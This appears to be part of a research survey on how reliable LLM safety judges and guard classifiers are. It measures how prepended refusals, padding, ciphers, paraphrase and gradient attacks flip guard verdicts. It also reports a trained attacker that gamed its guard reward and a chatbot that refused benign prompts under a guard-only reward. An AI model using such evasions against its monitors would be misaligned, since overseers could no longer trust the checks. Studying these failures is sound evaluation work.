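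WildGuard was the best of the four judges before text was added. With added text, it called all 100 texts safe, both harmful and harmless, and its accuracy fell to 50%. No other judge missed every harmful text, but the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose to 94% when Eiras and colleagues lengthened the added passage to at least 8,000 characters. ShieldGemma caught more harm when text was added after the response, but missed nearly all of it when text was added on both sides.

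A third alteration added an instruction telling the judge to approve the text. It caused only one more miss across the four classifiers, but for Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters, misses rose from 6% to 90% and false alarms from 16% to 90%. Selene Mini reversed most of its verdicts, perhaps because the added text confused it about which answer meant "harmful". If it had simply followed the instruction, it would have called everything safe and raised no false alarms.

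### Benign framing and general chat judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026; not the Gao of the overoptimization curves) is mainly about general chat models prompted to grade. It compares three small open chat models with the HarmBench classifier on 596 responses, each labeled by three people. Gao then added one of four benign framings to each harmful response that a judge had caught, without changing the harmful text: a refusal, friendly small talk, an educational purpose or a fictional setting.

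| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share judged harmful | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by at least one framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 39% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 88% | 100% |

Gao reports precision, recall and accuracy, which together imply that people had labelled about 270 of the responses, or 45%, harmful. We can use that count to calculate the share each judge classified as harmful. The same unaltered responses would give an attack success rate of 53% with one judge and 3% with another.

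Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision to remove false alarms. This lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%, but leaves Qwen2.5-7B's at 8% because that judge's errors are nearly all misses. Dividing by recall as well would give 45% for every judge here, but only because precision and recall were measured on the same texts as the success rate.

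The flip rates of the two Qwen models overstate the effect of framing, because the models already missed so many harmful responses that framing could do little further damage. The 100% covers only the 16 harmful responses that Qwen2.5-3B had caught. Gao did not tune the grading prompt, which may explain part of the low recall. The figure for Phi-3.5-mini is based on 175 responses and is more informative. If an attacker could choose the best framing for each response, the model's recall would fall from 65% to 28%.

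Larger chat models are not reliably more robust. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 chat models from 2023 and 2024 which of two responses was safer. When the responses were identical except for an added apology, GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. Command R usually chose the version without it, and the larger Command R Plus correctly called nearly all the pairs ties. A more realistic test compared responses from two different models and added the apology to one of them. The apology changed the win rate by at most 15 percentage points, while swapping the order of the responses changed it by up to 29.

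Evidence on newer chat models is thinner. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested them as guards that approve or block an AI agent's actions, using 64 proposed actions, five versions of each and three runs per version. Renaming a marker around untrusted text lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's block rate by 8 percentage points, and replacing the agent's tool names with meaningless ones raised it by 11. The same edits changed GPT-5.6 Luna's block rate by zero and one point. Haiku still blocked every unsafe action, so the edits changed only its false alarms. These edits were milder than placing a refusal before harmful text, and nobody independently checked that they preserved the labels. Still, Gao's figures of 57% to 100% come from small models from 2024 and probably overstate the weakness of current large ones.

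### An attack with access to the weights

The HarmBench classifier also resisted a search that used its own score to pick from a fixed library of framings. The search flipped 1 of 15 verdicts. Gao then used the classifier's weights, which make it possible to calculate how each small change to the input would move the score and to look for the changes that lower it most. This attack left the harmful text intact and optimized a short addition separately for each response.

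It flipped 21 of 30 verdicts, all of them cases where the classifier had put the probability of harm above 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 86%. The successful attacks needed 21 steps on average out of a permitted 50, which is a small budget for this method. In the other nine cases the probability of harm never fell below 93%, and it isn't clear whether a longer search would have moved it. (Some additions work on many inputs at once, which makes them far cheaper to use.)

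To confirm that the judges had been wrong, two annotators independently labelled 80 of the flipped responses. They agreed on 75, and after the other five were reviewed, all 80 were found to still contain the harmful content. In two of the five disputed cases, the added refusal had misled one of the annotators too.

This result is almost guaranteed because no attack altered the harmful text. But a content policy that allows fiction, or descriptions of a fraud for its potential victims, might permit some of the framed versions. Stating the policy in the judge's instructions may not help much, because *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that 13 judges, some general and some safety-specific, mostly applied their own standard of safety whatever definition the researchers gave them.

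### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gao recommends dedicated classifiers because they withstand benign framing, yet Eiras and colleagues found one that such framing defeats completely. Differences in the judges and alterations tested explain most of the conflict.

The HarmBench classifier is the only judge that both studies tested, and it withstood short additions in both. In *Know Thy Judge*, it failed on stories and very long additions, neither of which Gao tried. Gao's judges processed only the first 512 tokens (words or word fragments) of each response, so they would have missed most of an 8,000-character addition. Gao also tested the classifier on the set that its developers had used to validate it, which probably overstates its accuracy.

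Gao never tested WildGuard, but Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) did in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, using the same kind of alteration. They put three short refusal sentences, one at a time, before each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest. They counted a response as lost if any of the three changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard | Harmful responses caught | Lost after a refusal sentence |
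|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67% | 38% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 76% | 16% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 81% | 6% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71% | 6% |

Both columns are shares of all the harmful responses. After the alteration, WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful responses it had previously caught, a higher flip rate than the 39% that a refusal produced in Phi-3.5-mini. A dedicated classifier can therefore be more fragile than a general chat model under much the same alteration. WildGuard also missed a third of the unaltered harmful responses here, compared with one in 50 in the sample that Eiras and colleagues used.

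### Cues that went with safe text in training

WildGuard's weakness most likely comes from its training data. Feng and colleagues counted 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in that data, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". Developers often build such data by collecting refusals from a well-behaved chatbot as safe answers and compliant responses from an unrestricted one as harmful answers. A guard can then do well in training by treating refusal language as proof of safety, because no example shows a refusal followed by harmful instructions.

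GuardReasoner's training data are only slightly less lopsided, with 114 harmful examples among 19,750 refusals. The developers of the Nemotron guard's training dataset added 5,200 safe responses that do more than refuse, for instance by explaining a danger or suggesting an alternative. Inserted refusals made this guard miss barely more harmful responses than unrelated control sentences did. The control sentences made it miss 5% of the harmful responses but made WildGuard miss 0.7%, so WildGuard's problem is with refusals rather than inserted text in general.

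These guards differ in more than their training data, so comparing them cannot prove the cause. The results within WildGuard are stronger evidence. A fragment of a refusal changed its verdict from harmful to harmless on 5% of the harmful responses, while the complete sentence did so on 21%. Mistaking the whole reply for a refusal does not fully explain the guards' errors. When a refusal sentence made Qwen3Guard 8B classify a harmful reply as harmless, its separate verdict on refusal changed in only 19% of cases.

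User prompts carry similar cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that the safe prompts in WildGuard's training data tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands. When they appended words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts, WildGuard's misses rose to only 20, but another guard, NemoGuard, went from about 40 misses to 135.

If most harmful examples in training were plain instructions, a guard may partly rely on the look of instructions. That could explain why stories get past it, though *Know Thy Judge* doesn't test this. Even ordinary rewording seems to be enough to change a guard's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase responses without trying to get them past the guards. For six guards, at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict on 36% to 75% of the responses the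 guard had classified as unsafe with high confidence, but on fewer than 1% of those it had classified as safe with high confidence.

That asymmetry would be worrying if the classifier were used as a reward, because a chatbot would tend to gain approval just by varying its wording. But nobody had labelled the responses for harm, and some of the flips may have corrected false alarms. The samples also look small, since percentages such as 35.71 and 53.12 match 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32.

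### Obfuscation and encoding

Benign framing leaves the harmful words readable, whereas obfuscation and encoding disguise them with misspellings, substituted characters or ciphers. This changes the tokens the guard receives. Common words usually have their own tokens, but encoded text contains few familiar strings, so the tokenizer splits it into many short fragments. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives a 613-character passage that takes 128 tokens in English and 294 after a simple letter cipher. A guard that learned to recognize harm in ordinary text has little basis for recognizing it in these fragments.

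Whether a safety classifier can still recognize harm in encoded text depends on whether its underlying model can decode the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tests this with detectors that read a language model's internal activations. On harmful text in five ciphers that the model could not read, the detectors scored around 60% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. After the researchers trained the model to read the ciphers, the detectors came close to the 99.9% they reached on plain text. Safety classifiers are often smaller than the chatbots they check, to save time and money, so a chatbot may be able to write text that its classifier cannot read.

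Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guardrail models on typos, camouflaged keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions. They found that even these crude disguises could evade most of the models.

Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, tested how random typing and scanning errors affect safety classification, using 900 human-labelled Polish texts with 1 to 20 errors in each. The F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.75 for Llama Guard 3, from 0.77 to 0.68 for WildGuard and from 0.81 to 0.56 for GPT-4.1, a far larger general model. For a small classifier the researchers trained on 6,487 Polish examples, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. Training on Polish seems to have mattered more than model size. The scores average over safe and unsafe texts, so they don't show how much of the drop came from unsafe texts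 being labelled safe.

If a user and a chatbot have agreed on private meanings for ordinary words, a harmful answer will look harmless on its own, even to a very capable judge. To catch such answers, the classifier described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reads each answer together with its prompt.

### Would training find these outputs?

In all of these tests, the researchers or their software altered the text. The results show how a guard treats such altered text, but not whether a model in training would start writing it unprompted.

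Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are harmful at the start and that one harmful answer in a thousand opens with a refusal. A run with 76,800 scored answers, like those of Lee and colleagues, would then contain about 31 harmful answers that open with a refusal, even if training never made them more common. That may be enough for the habit to spread, particularly since a refusal can precede harmful text on any topic. A chatbot is much less likely to answer in cipher without being asked, and it would almost never produce by chance the kind of added text that researchers found by searching with the classifier's weights.

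With a pass/fail guard, plain refusals pass too, so the habit would also need a second reward, such as helpfulness, or accidental drift to favour it over refusing.

A low flip rate does not guarantee that a classifier will hold up under training, because training may settle on a change that nobody tested. The HarmBench classifier kept 97% of its correct "harmful" verdicts under all four of Gao's framings, but failed on 21 of 30 texts when an optimizer selected the added text.

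## Attack searches rechecked by human raters

Automated red-teaming pushes a judge in the other direction, toward "unsafe" verdicts. The judge's scores may guide the next attempts against the model under attack (the victim model) or select which of its answers to keep. The same judge often decides afterwards whether the attack succeeded, so a false alarm can distort both the search and the published result.

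Well-trained victim models refuse most attempts, and the low base rate of successful attacks lowers the judge's precision. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for finding security holes, describes a red-team program with a crude scorer that only looked for certain strings of text. The program reported many jailbreaks, but when the researchers read the answers, most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The researchers estimate that scorers of this kind flag about 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones. At those rates, if one attempt in twenty works, only about 14% of the recorded successes are real.

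Judges built from language models make less obvious mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects several from earlier studies. One classifier flagged responses that consisted only of an end-of-text or unknown-word marker. Two other judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. An error rate measured on one victim model may therefore be wrong for another.

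### How the audit chose its outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at ICML 2026, compares judges with human raters across several attacks. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set and attacked four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B.

The researchers used five attacks and grouped them by how much each relies on a judge. They classed GCG-REINFORCE, which uses judge scores in its search, as "explicit" judge hacking, best-of-N as "implicit" judge hacking, and direct prompting, GCG and PAIR as no judge hacking. The last group is not a clean control, because the paper describes PAIR as using feedback from a safety judge, and the researchers strengthened direct prompting with repeated sampling, which gives a judge more chances to produce a false positive.

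Most attack attempts fail, and paying people to read thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. The researchers ran every output through StrongREJECT, an automated judge that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, and sent people only those that scored above 0.5. They labelled 2,370 of these themselves and hired outside raters, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, to label the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired raters' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

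Raters saw the original request and scored the answer from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The bar for harm was low, since any score of 3 or more counted as harmful, including partial help with heavy caveats. The answer did not have to be correct either, so malicious code that would never run could still count.

Even so, only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs (22%) were rated harmful. The paper gives this count, along with 5,205 harmless outputs, but swaps the percentages, printing 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless. The distribution of scores supports the counts. The number of outputs falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, so the two harmless levels must hold at least two fifths of the total, which is too many for 78% to be harmful.

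StrongREJECT's precision on these outputs was thus about 22%. The raters judged nearly four in five of the "successes" to be refusals or evasions, by their generous standard. The 22% pools attacks and models that contributed unequal numbers of outputs, so it isn't an estimate for any particular attack.

### Near chance, on a hard sample

The researchers then tested four other judges (Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, AegisGuard and JailJudge) on 2,746 of the labelled outputs. Each pairing of attack and victim model had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' overall accuracy ranged from 51% to 59%, with the HarmBench classifier highest. Gao had measured 90% accuracy for the same classifier on its developers' own validation set.

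A different threshold would not have helped much. The usual check is the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on any threshold, and random scoring would give 0.5. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. Averaging several judges' scores did not produce a clear relationship with the human ratings either.

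Optimization against a judge is at most one of several causes of the gap between 0.48 and 0.64. Direct prompting involves no search against a judge, yet it was among the hardest attacks to judge on the same victim model. The HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of those outputs, compared with 58% for direct prompting of the larger Gemma. Outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average, and accuracy also varied with the subject of the request.

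The coin flip in the paper's title applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. If a first judge sees 10,000 answers, passes 9,700 plain refusals and flags the other 300, a second judge that recognizes every refusal but guesses on the flagged answers is right 98.5% of the time overall. A judge can therefore have an excellent benchmark score despite near-chance accuracy on the flagged answers, and that near-chance accuracy doesn't imply that it would fail half the time on ordinary chatbot traffic. In attack research, though, the flagged answers determine the published success rate.

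The human raters labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the audit can reveal StrongREJECT's false alarms but not its misses. The audit also excludes answers that another judge, such as Llama Guard 3, would have flagged but StrongREJECT did not, so it cannot give the precision of the other four judges when they select the outputs themselves.

Some requests were much easier to judge than others. The researchers released the 41 requests on which the judges did best as ReliableBench, and average accuracy on this subset was 70%. They selected the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new outputs would probably be somewhat lower.

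### Harm over the course of a search

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human-rated harm stayed largely flat from early to late stages of optimization, and that the outputs did not become easier to classify. If the attacks worked by drawing out increasingly harmful answers, the human ratings should have risen. The researchers suggest that attacks may be optimizing toward noise in the judge.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for false alarms. If the search was getting better at fooling judges, judge scores should have risen while human ratings stayed flat, but the judge scores did not rise consistently either. The human ratings also cover only flagged outputs. An attack could raise the share of flagged answers from 1% to 50%, and with it the number of harmful answers, without making the average flagged answer more harmful. In an appendix, the researchers make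 a similar suggestion, that attacks mainly break down the victim model's refusals and that StrongREJECT had already filtered out most refusals at every stage.

### Correcting the success rate

The audit's simplest remedy, which Gao also recommends, is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. In an invented example, two attacks are each run on 100 requests. Attack A gets at least one flagged answer on 90 requests, but only 20% of its flagged answers are harmful. Attack B gets at least one on 50 requests, and 60% of its flagged answers are harmful.

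| | Reported success | Precision | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Attack B | 50% | 60% | 30% |

The correction reverses the ranking. Similarly, in the paper's leading example, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. A developer who relied on the uncorrected figures would have spent effort defending against the least effective of the attacks compared.

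The classifier's errors differ between attacks and victim models, so someone has to measure its precision for each combination by labeling a sample of the attack's own flagged outputs. Using the HarmBench classifier's 84% precision on its validation set instead would lower attack A's success rate only from 90% to 76%, still far above attack B's.

Multiplying by precision also assumes that each request has only one flagged answer. The researchers found that one flagged answer from best-of-N gave very low confidence that the attack had worked, and they recommend collecting several per request. But errors tend to cluster on certain prompts. A person still has to read the answers, because a long attack can collect ten false alarms on a request that the victim model never answers harmfully.

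The correction cannot restore harmful answers that the judge missed, so it can leave a false difference between two victim models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, each model gives in to half of all attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge has 90% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate on the first model, and 76% recall and a 16% false-alarm rate on the second. Multiplying by precision turns 60% into 45% and 46% into 38%, which leaves a seven-point gap between equally vulnerable models. To remove the gap, an evaluator would also need the judge's recall on each model, which requires labels for answers that the judge passed.

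Unequal numbers of tries can also distort a comparison, even with a perfect judge. An earlier study gave each of 17 attacks about 50 tries per request and compared them with a baseline that sent the plain request once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries per request too, it succeeded 83% of the time. The two studies used different judges, so the remaining five-point gap means little.

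Some of those successes were not harmful in any case. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation. Even when a judge correctly reports compliance with such a request, it adds a false success to the count.

### Judges that are wrong together

An obvious safeguard is to ask a second judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures how much agreement between judges is worth. If p is the share of judges that flag an output, its concordance score is

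1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. The researchers averaged this score for each of the 100 requests and compared it with accuracy. They found that high agreement did not reliably indicate correct verdicts. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

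The researchers also held out one judge at a time and measured its accuracy on the outputs that the other three had misjudged. This was much lower than the judge's usual accuracy, which was somewhere above 50%. If the judges' errors were unrelated, the two would have been about the same.

| Held-out judge | Accuracy where all three others were wrong | Accuracy where exactly one other was right |
|---|---|---|
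| Llama Guard 3 | 17% | 34% |
| HarmBench classifier | 30% | 45% |
| AegisGuard | 23% | 35% |
| JailJudge | 18% | 37% |

The researchers conclude that some outputs are hard for judges in general. They collected 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges was right and released them as a second test set, JudgeStressTest.

A shared bias could produce nearly the same figures without any output being especially confusing. Suppose each judge flags 85% of the harmful outputs and 75% of the harmless ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. Each is then right 55% of the time on a balanced set. Three judges will almost never all miss a harmful output, so when three are wrong, they have nearly always flagged a harmless one. The fourth judge has only a 25% chance of passing it. Under these assumptions, at most one of the four judges would be right on 38% of the outputs. If the researchers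 drew the 971 from the balanced set, they make up 35% of it.

The judges may all tend to flag anything that doesn't look like a plain refusal. A majority vote among three such judges would make that worse, flagging 84% of the harmless outputs, compared with 75% for each judge alone.

Mistaken human labels probably account for part of the overlap too. If all four judges flag an output and a single rater calls it harmless, the rater may be wrong. The check on the outside raters suggests an error rate of 5%, which would mean about 137 wrong labels in the balanced set, many of them among the 971.

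Chouldechova and colleagues ran a related test on Llama 2 models. In one condition, the final judge also selected which answer to grade. In the other, a separate model, trained in the same way as the judge but on different examples, made the selection. Using a separate model lowered measured success only modestly. The small drop could mean that the judge made few errors, but two models with such similar training could also easily share false alarms. Some evaluators now use judges from different developers. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), for example, counts a jailbreak only if four of five such judges confirm it.

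### Misses in other human checks

Other human checks show that judges in red-teaming do not always err toward success, but those in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which concerns attacks on AI agents that load add-on instructions, did. Its researchers checked equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures against records of what the agent had done. They agreed with 94% of one judge's verdicts and 98% of another's, and every error was a false success. Since successes made up half of the verdicts checked, 12% of the first judge's successes and 4% of the second's were false. These judges did far better than those in the coin-flip audit, perhaps because they could look for a specific action by the agent instead of weighing how harmful a piece of writing was.

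By contrast, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that its automated evaluator undercounted successful jailbreaks. Its team labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand and rechecked every disagreement with the evaluator without seeing the earlier labels. False alarms were rare, but the evaluator missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If that miss rate held for all attempts and false alarms were negligible, a measured success rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 52%. The human labellers were red-teamers without expertise in biology or the other subjects, so the biology figure in particular may be inaccurate.

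The effect of these errors depends partly on the number of attempts. An evaluator that misses a quarter of harmful answers will substantially understate the success rate of an attack that gets one try per request. An attack with thousands of tries counts as successful if the evaluator flags any one answer, so a few misses hardly affect its measured success rate, while every try is another chance for a false alarm to raise it. The case that judge errors inflate attack success is therefore strongest for best-of-N attacks and weaker for attacks that submit a single answer.

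### Attackers that abandon the request

Reinforcement learning can also train the attacker, with a guard's "unsafe" verdict as the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way. For each harmful request, the attacker wrote a prompt meant to get the victim model to fulfil it. Qwen3Guard then labelled the victim's answer, and the reward was 1 for "unsafe", 0.5 for "controversial" and 0 for "safe".

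When this was the only reward, it kept rising during training while the attacker's prompts gradually stopped including the assigned request. In one case, the request was for a social security number, but the final prompt contained only rules for formatting the response. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the guard, which gave high rewards even when the prompts did not reliably produce harmful answers.

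The measurements support only part of this account. They show reward rising as the prompts' consistency with the request fell, so the attacker had clearly stopped doing its assigned task, but they do not include human labels for the victim's answers. Some answers may have been harmful in a way nobody had asked for, in which case the guard's verdict was right and the reward failed because it did not check the subject. Others may have been harmless and wrongly flagged by the guard. Only the second case would be an error by the guard, although both count as reward hacking.

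To prevent the drift, Zhang and colleagues added a gate that compares the attacker's prompt with the original request:

reward = guard's score if similarity(prompt, request) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where τ is a fixed threshold. Earlier methods compared the victim's answer with the request instead, which meant querying the victim model even for prompts that had wandered off. Checking the prompt first avoids that cost. It is a less direct test, and Zhang and colleagues present their mathematical argument for it as a local motivation, not a proof that the two comparisons are interchangeable.

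The gate also does not filter out the guard's false alarms. If a prompt stays close to the request and draws a harmless answer that the guard flags, the attacker still gets the full reward. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues regraded the finished attacker's results with GPT-4.1. Average success was 86% under GPT-4.1 and 93% under Qwen3Guard. The small difference suggests that the attacker had not learned tricks that work only on Qwen3Guard, but it does not rule out errors that the two judges share.

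Other teams build the check into the scoring of the answer. *SEMA* (2026) trains an attacker for longer conversations and rewards it for final answers that are risky, detailed and matched to the original request, so drifting from that request lowers the score. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters that OpenAI added to keep its trained red-team model from exploiting the scoring of jailbreaks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), attackers rewrite harmful requests to get them past a monitor. A rewrite counts as a success only if an automated rater finds the resulting answer at least as harmful as a baseline answer to the original request. A rewrite that has lost its harmful purpose should fail this test, because the victim model will answer it harmlessly, unless the rater mistakes that answer for a harmful one.

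## Language models tuned to pass a safety classifier

Training a chatbot to be harmless rewards "safe" verdicts, the opposite of training an attacker, so the errors to worry about here are misses.

Some of the oldest and best evidence from human raters comes from Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021). In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, they tried to stop a 1.4-billion-parameter model from writing toxic text, meaning text rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. They measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that scores each text from 0 to 1.

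### Less toxic text, and mostly false alarms at the top

The DeepMind team used three methods, separately and together. First, they removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, and the strictest threshold left only 22% of the documents. Second, they filtered the output with a different classifier, which is best-of-N with a small N. The model wrote up to four continuations, and they kept the first with a very low score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. Third, they steered the model as it wrote, adjusting its internal state toward low predicted toxicity while keeping its word probabilities close to the original ones.

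For each prompt, the model then wrote 25 short continuations. The table shows how often at least one of them scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Steering alone | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| Strictest data filter alone | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter alone | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| All three | 8% | 1% | 0% |
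| Best earlier result (GPT-2 with steering) | 49% | 17% | 5% |

The paper's headline reductions, 6-fold on toxic prompts and 17-fold on non-toxic ones, are relative to the best earlier result. The reductions are larger relative to the team's own untreated model.

At least three people rated the toxicity of each of 300 continuations per setting. Toxicity fell by their ratings too, largely in line with the classifier's scores. But after strong intervention, most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 were false alarms, many of which mentioned a social group. With the strictest data filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

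Precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer, so these false alarms don't show that the model had learned to exploit the classifier. But they limit what further optimization can achieve, because lowering the scores further might mostly remove harmless text.

The ratings are less informative about misses. The researchers oversampled high-scoring continuations, since a random sample would have contained very few, and then reweighted the results. This gives a good estimate of false alarms among the highest-scoring texts, but it left relatively few ratings of low-scoring texts, where misses would be.

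### What the filtered models lost

The filters also removed harmless text. Welbl and colleagues measured the damage by the model's loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. The model trained on the most strictly filtered data had about the same overall loss as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

Filtering raised the model's loss more on text about some groups than others. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but afterwards it did worse on those about women. Among the texts about different ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African-American English were already harder for the model than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

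Perspective also gave a misleading comparison of the dialects. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, it found toxic continuations more often after African-American English, even with the strictest data filter (22% of prompts, compared with 14%). Human raters gave those continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

Output filtering can do similar harm almost invisibly. If a filter keeps every text with a probability of at least ε, the filtered model gives each text at least ε times its original probability. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

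ln(1/ε) / n.

Suppose a biased filter rejects 99% of texts about women. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046, although the model may produce such texts a hundred times less often. A developer who checks only the average loss could easily overlook this.

### Refusal as the easiest way to pass

Unlike a model completing web text, a chatbot can refuse a request. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows what happens when a chatbot is rewarded only for a guard model's approval. In October 2025, the Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot that can answer directly or write out its thinking first, on harmful requests from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Some of the requests were disguised. The team sampled eight answers to each prompt and discarded prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because equal rewards would have taught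 the model nothing.

The guard-only reward was

1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the thinking and the answer "safe",
0 otherwise.

A "controversial" label therefore earned nothing. The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score h from a separate reward model:

min(−10, h) if the thinking or the answer is unsafe,
min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal,
h otherwise.

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. The last column gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general answer quality.

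| | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct answers, guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct answers, hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| With thinking, before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| With thinking, guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
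| With thinking, hybrid reward | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

With the guard-only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything, with a refusal rate of 96.6%. If that rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused about 2,135 of them. Only 2,000 prompts were harmful, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones.

The guard classified the refusals correctly, since a refusal is harmless, but the reward left out something the developers wanted. Standard ability tests would barely have revealed the problem, because the model's direct-mode scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science rose by 0.4 and 0.3 points.

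After training, the model refused 96.6% of the time, more often than theory alone would have predicted. With a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty, the ideal optimum is the starting model conditioned on approval, and conditioning can never make an approved answer less likely. Before training, at least 34.6% of the direct answers were safe by Qwen3-235B's standard without being refusals (47.5% safe minus 12.9% refusals). If Qwen3Guard approved roughly the same answers, their share should have stayed the same or grown.

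The most likely reason is that all prompts share one set of weights. The same refusal gets full reward on every prompt, while a safe and informative answer has to fit the specific request. The refusal can therefore spread across prompts, as the shared wrong answer did in the multiplication experiment.

The hybrid reward removes this shortcut by giving refusals at most −5, even when the request is harmful. To score higher, the model has to write a safe response that isn't a refusal, such as a warning or general information about the topic. After training, it refused less often than before in both modes, although nine in ten test prompts were harmful. Arena-Hard scores rose, but the science score with thinking fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

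It also makes misses more valuable. Suppose a harmful answer scores 3 for helpfulness and a harmless alternative scores 2. The harmful answer earns −10 if the guard catches it and 3 if the guard misses it, which is more than the harmless alternative earns and far more than a refusal does. This is the two-reward problem from the theory section.

### Two outside judges that disagree

The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard as the reward in training but graded the trained models with WildGuard and a much larger chat model, Qwen3-235B, because of the risk of what they call "metric hack". Training raises Qwen3Guard's approval rate whether the model becomes safer or only learns what the guard misses, so a high approval rate doesn't show which happened.

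These two agree almost perfectly on the guard-only model, whose answers are nearly all refusals. They disagree on the hybrid one:

| Direct answers judged unsafe | Before training | After hybrid training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 35.3% | 1.9% | 95% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.5% | 13.5% | 74% |

Both judges measured a large improvement, so the model almost certainly became safer. The amount of remaining harm is much less clear, because one judge's estimate is seven times the other's.

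One possible explanation is that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard miss the same kinds of harmful answers. If WildGuard also misses the harmful answers that survive training against Qwen3Guard, its count will fall by a larger proportion than the true number. If Qwen3-235B is right about every answer and WildGuard raises no false alarms, WildGuard's recall fell from 67% before training (35.3 / 52.5) to 14% afterwards (1.9 / 13.5).

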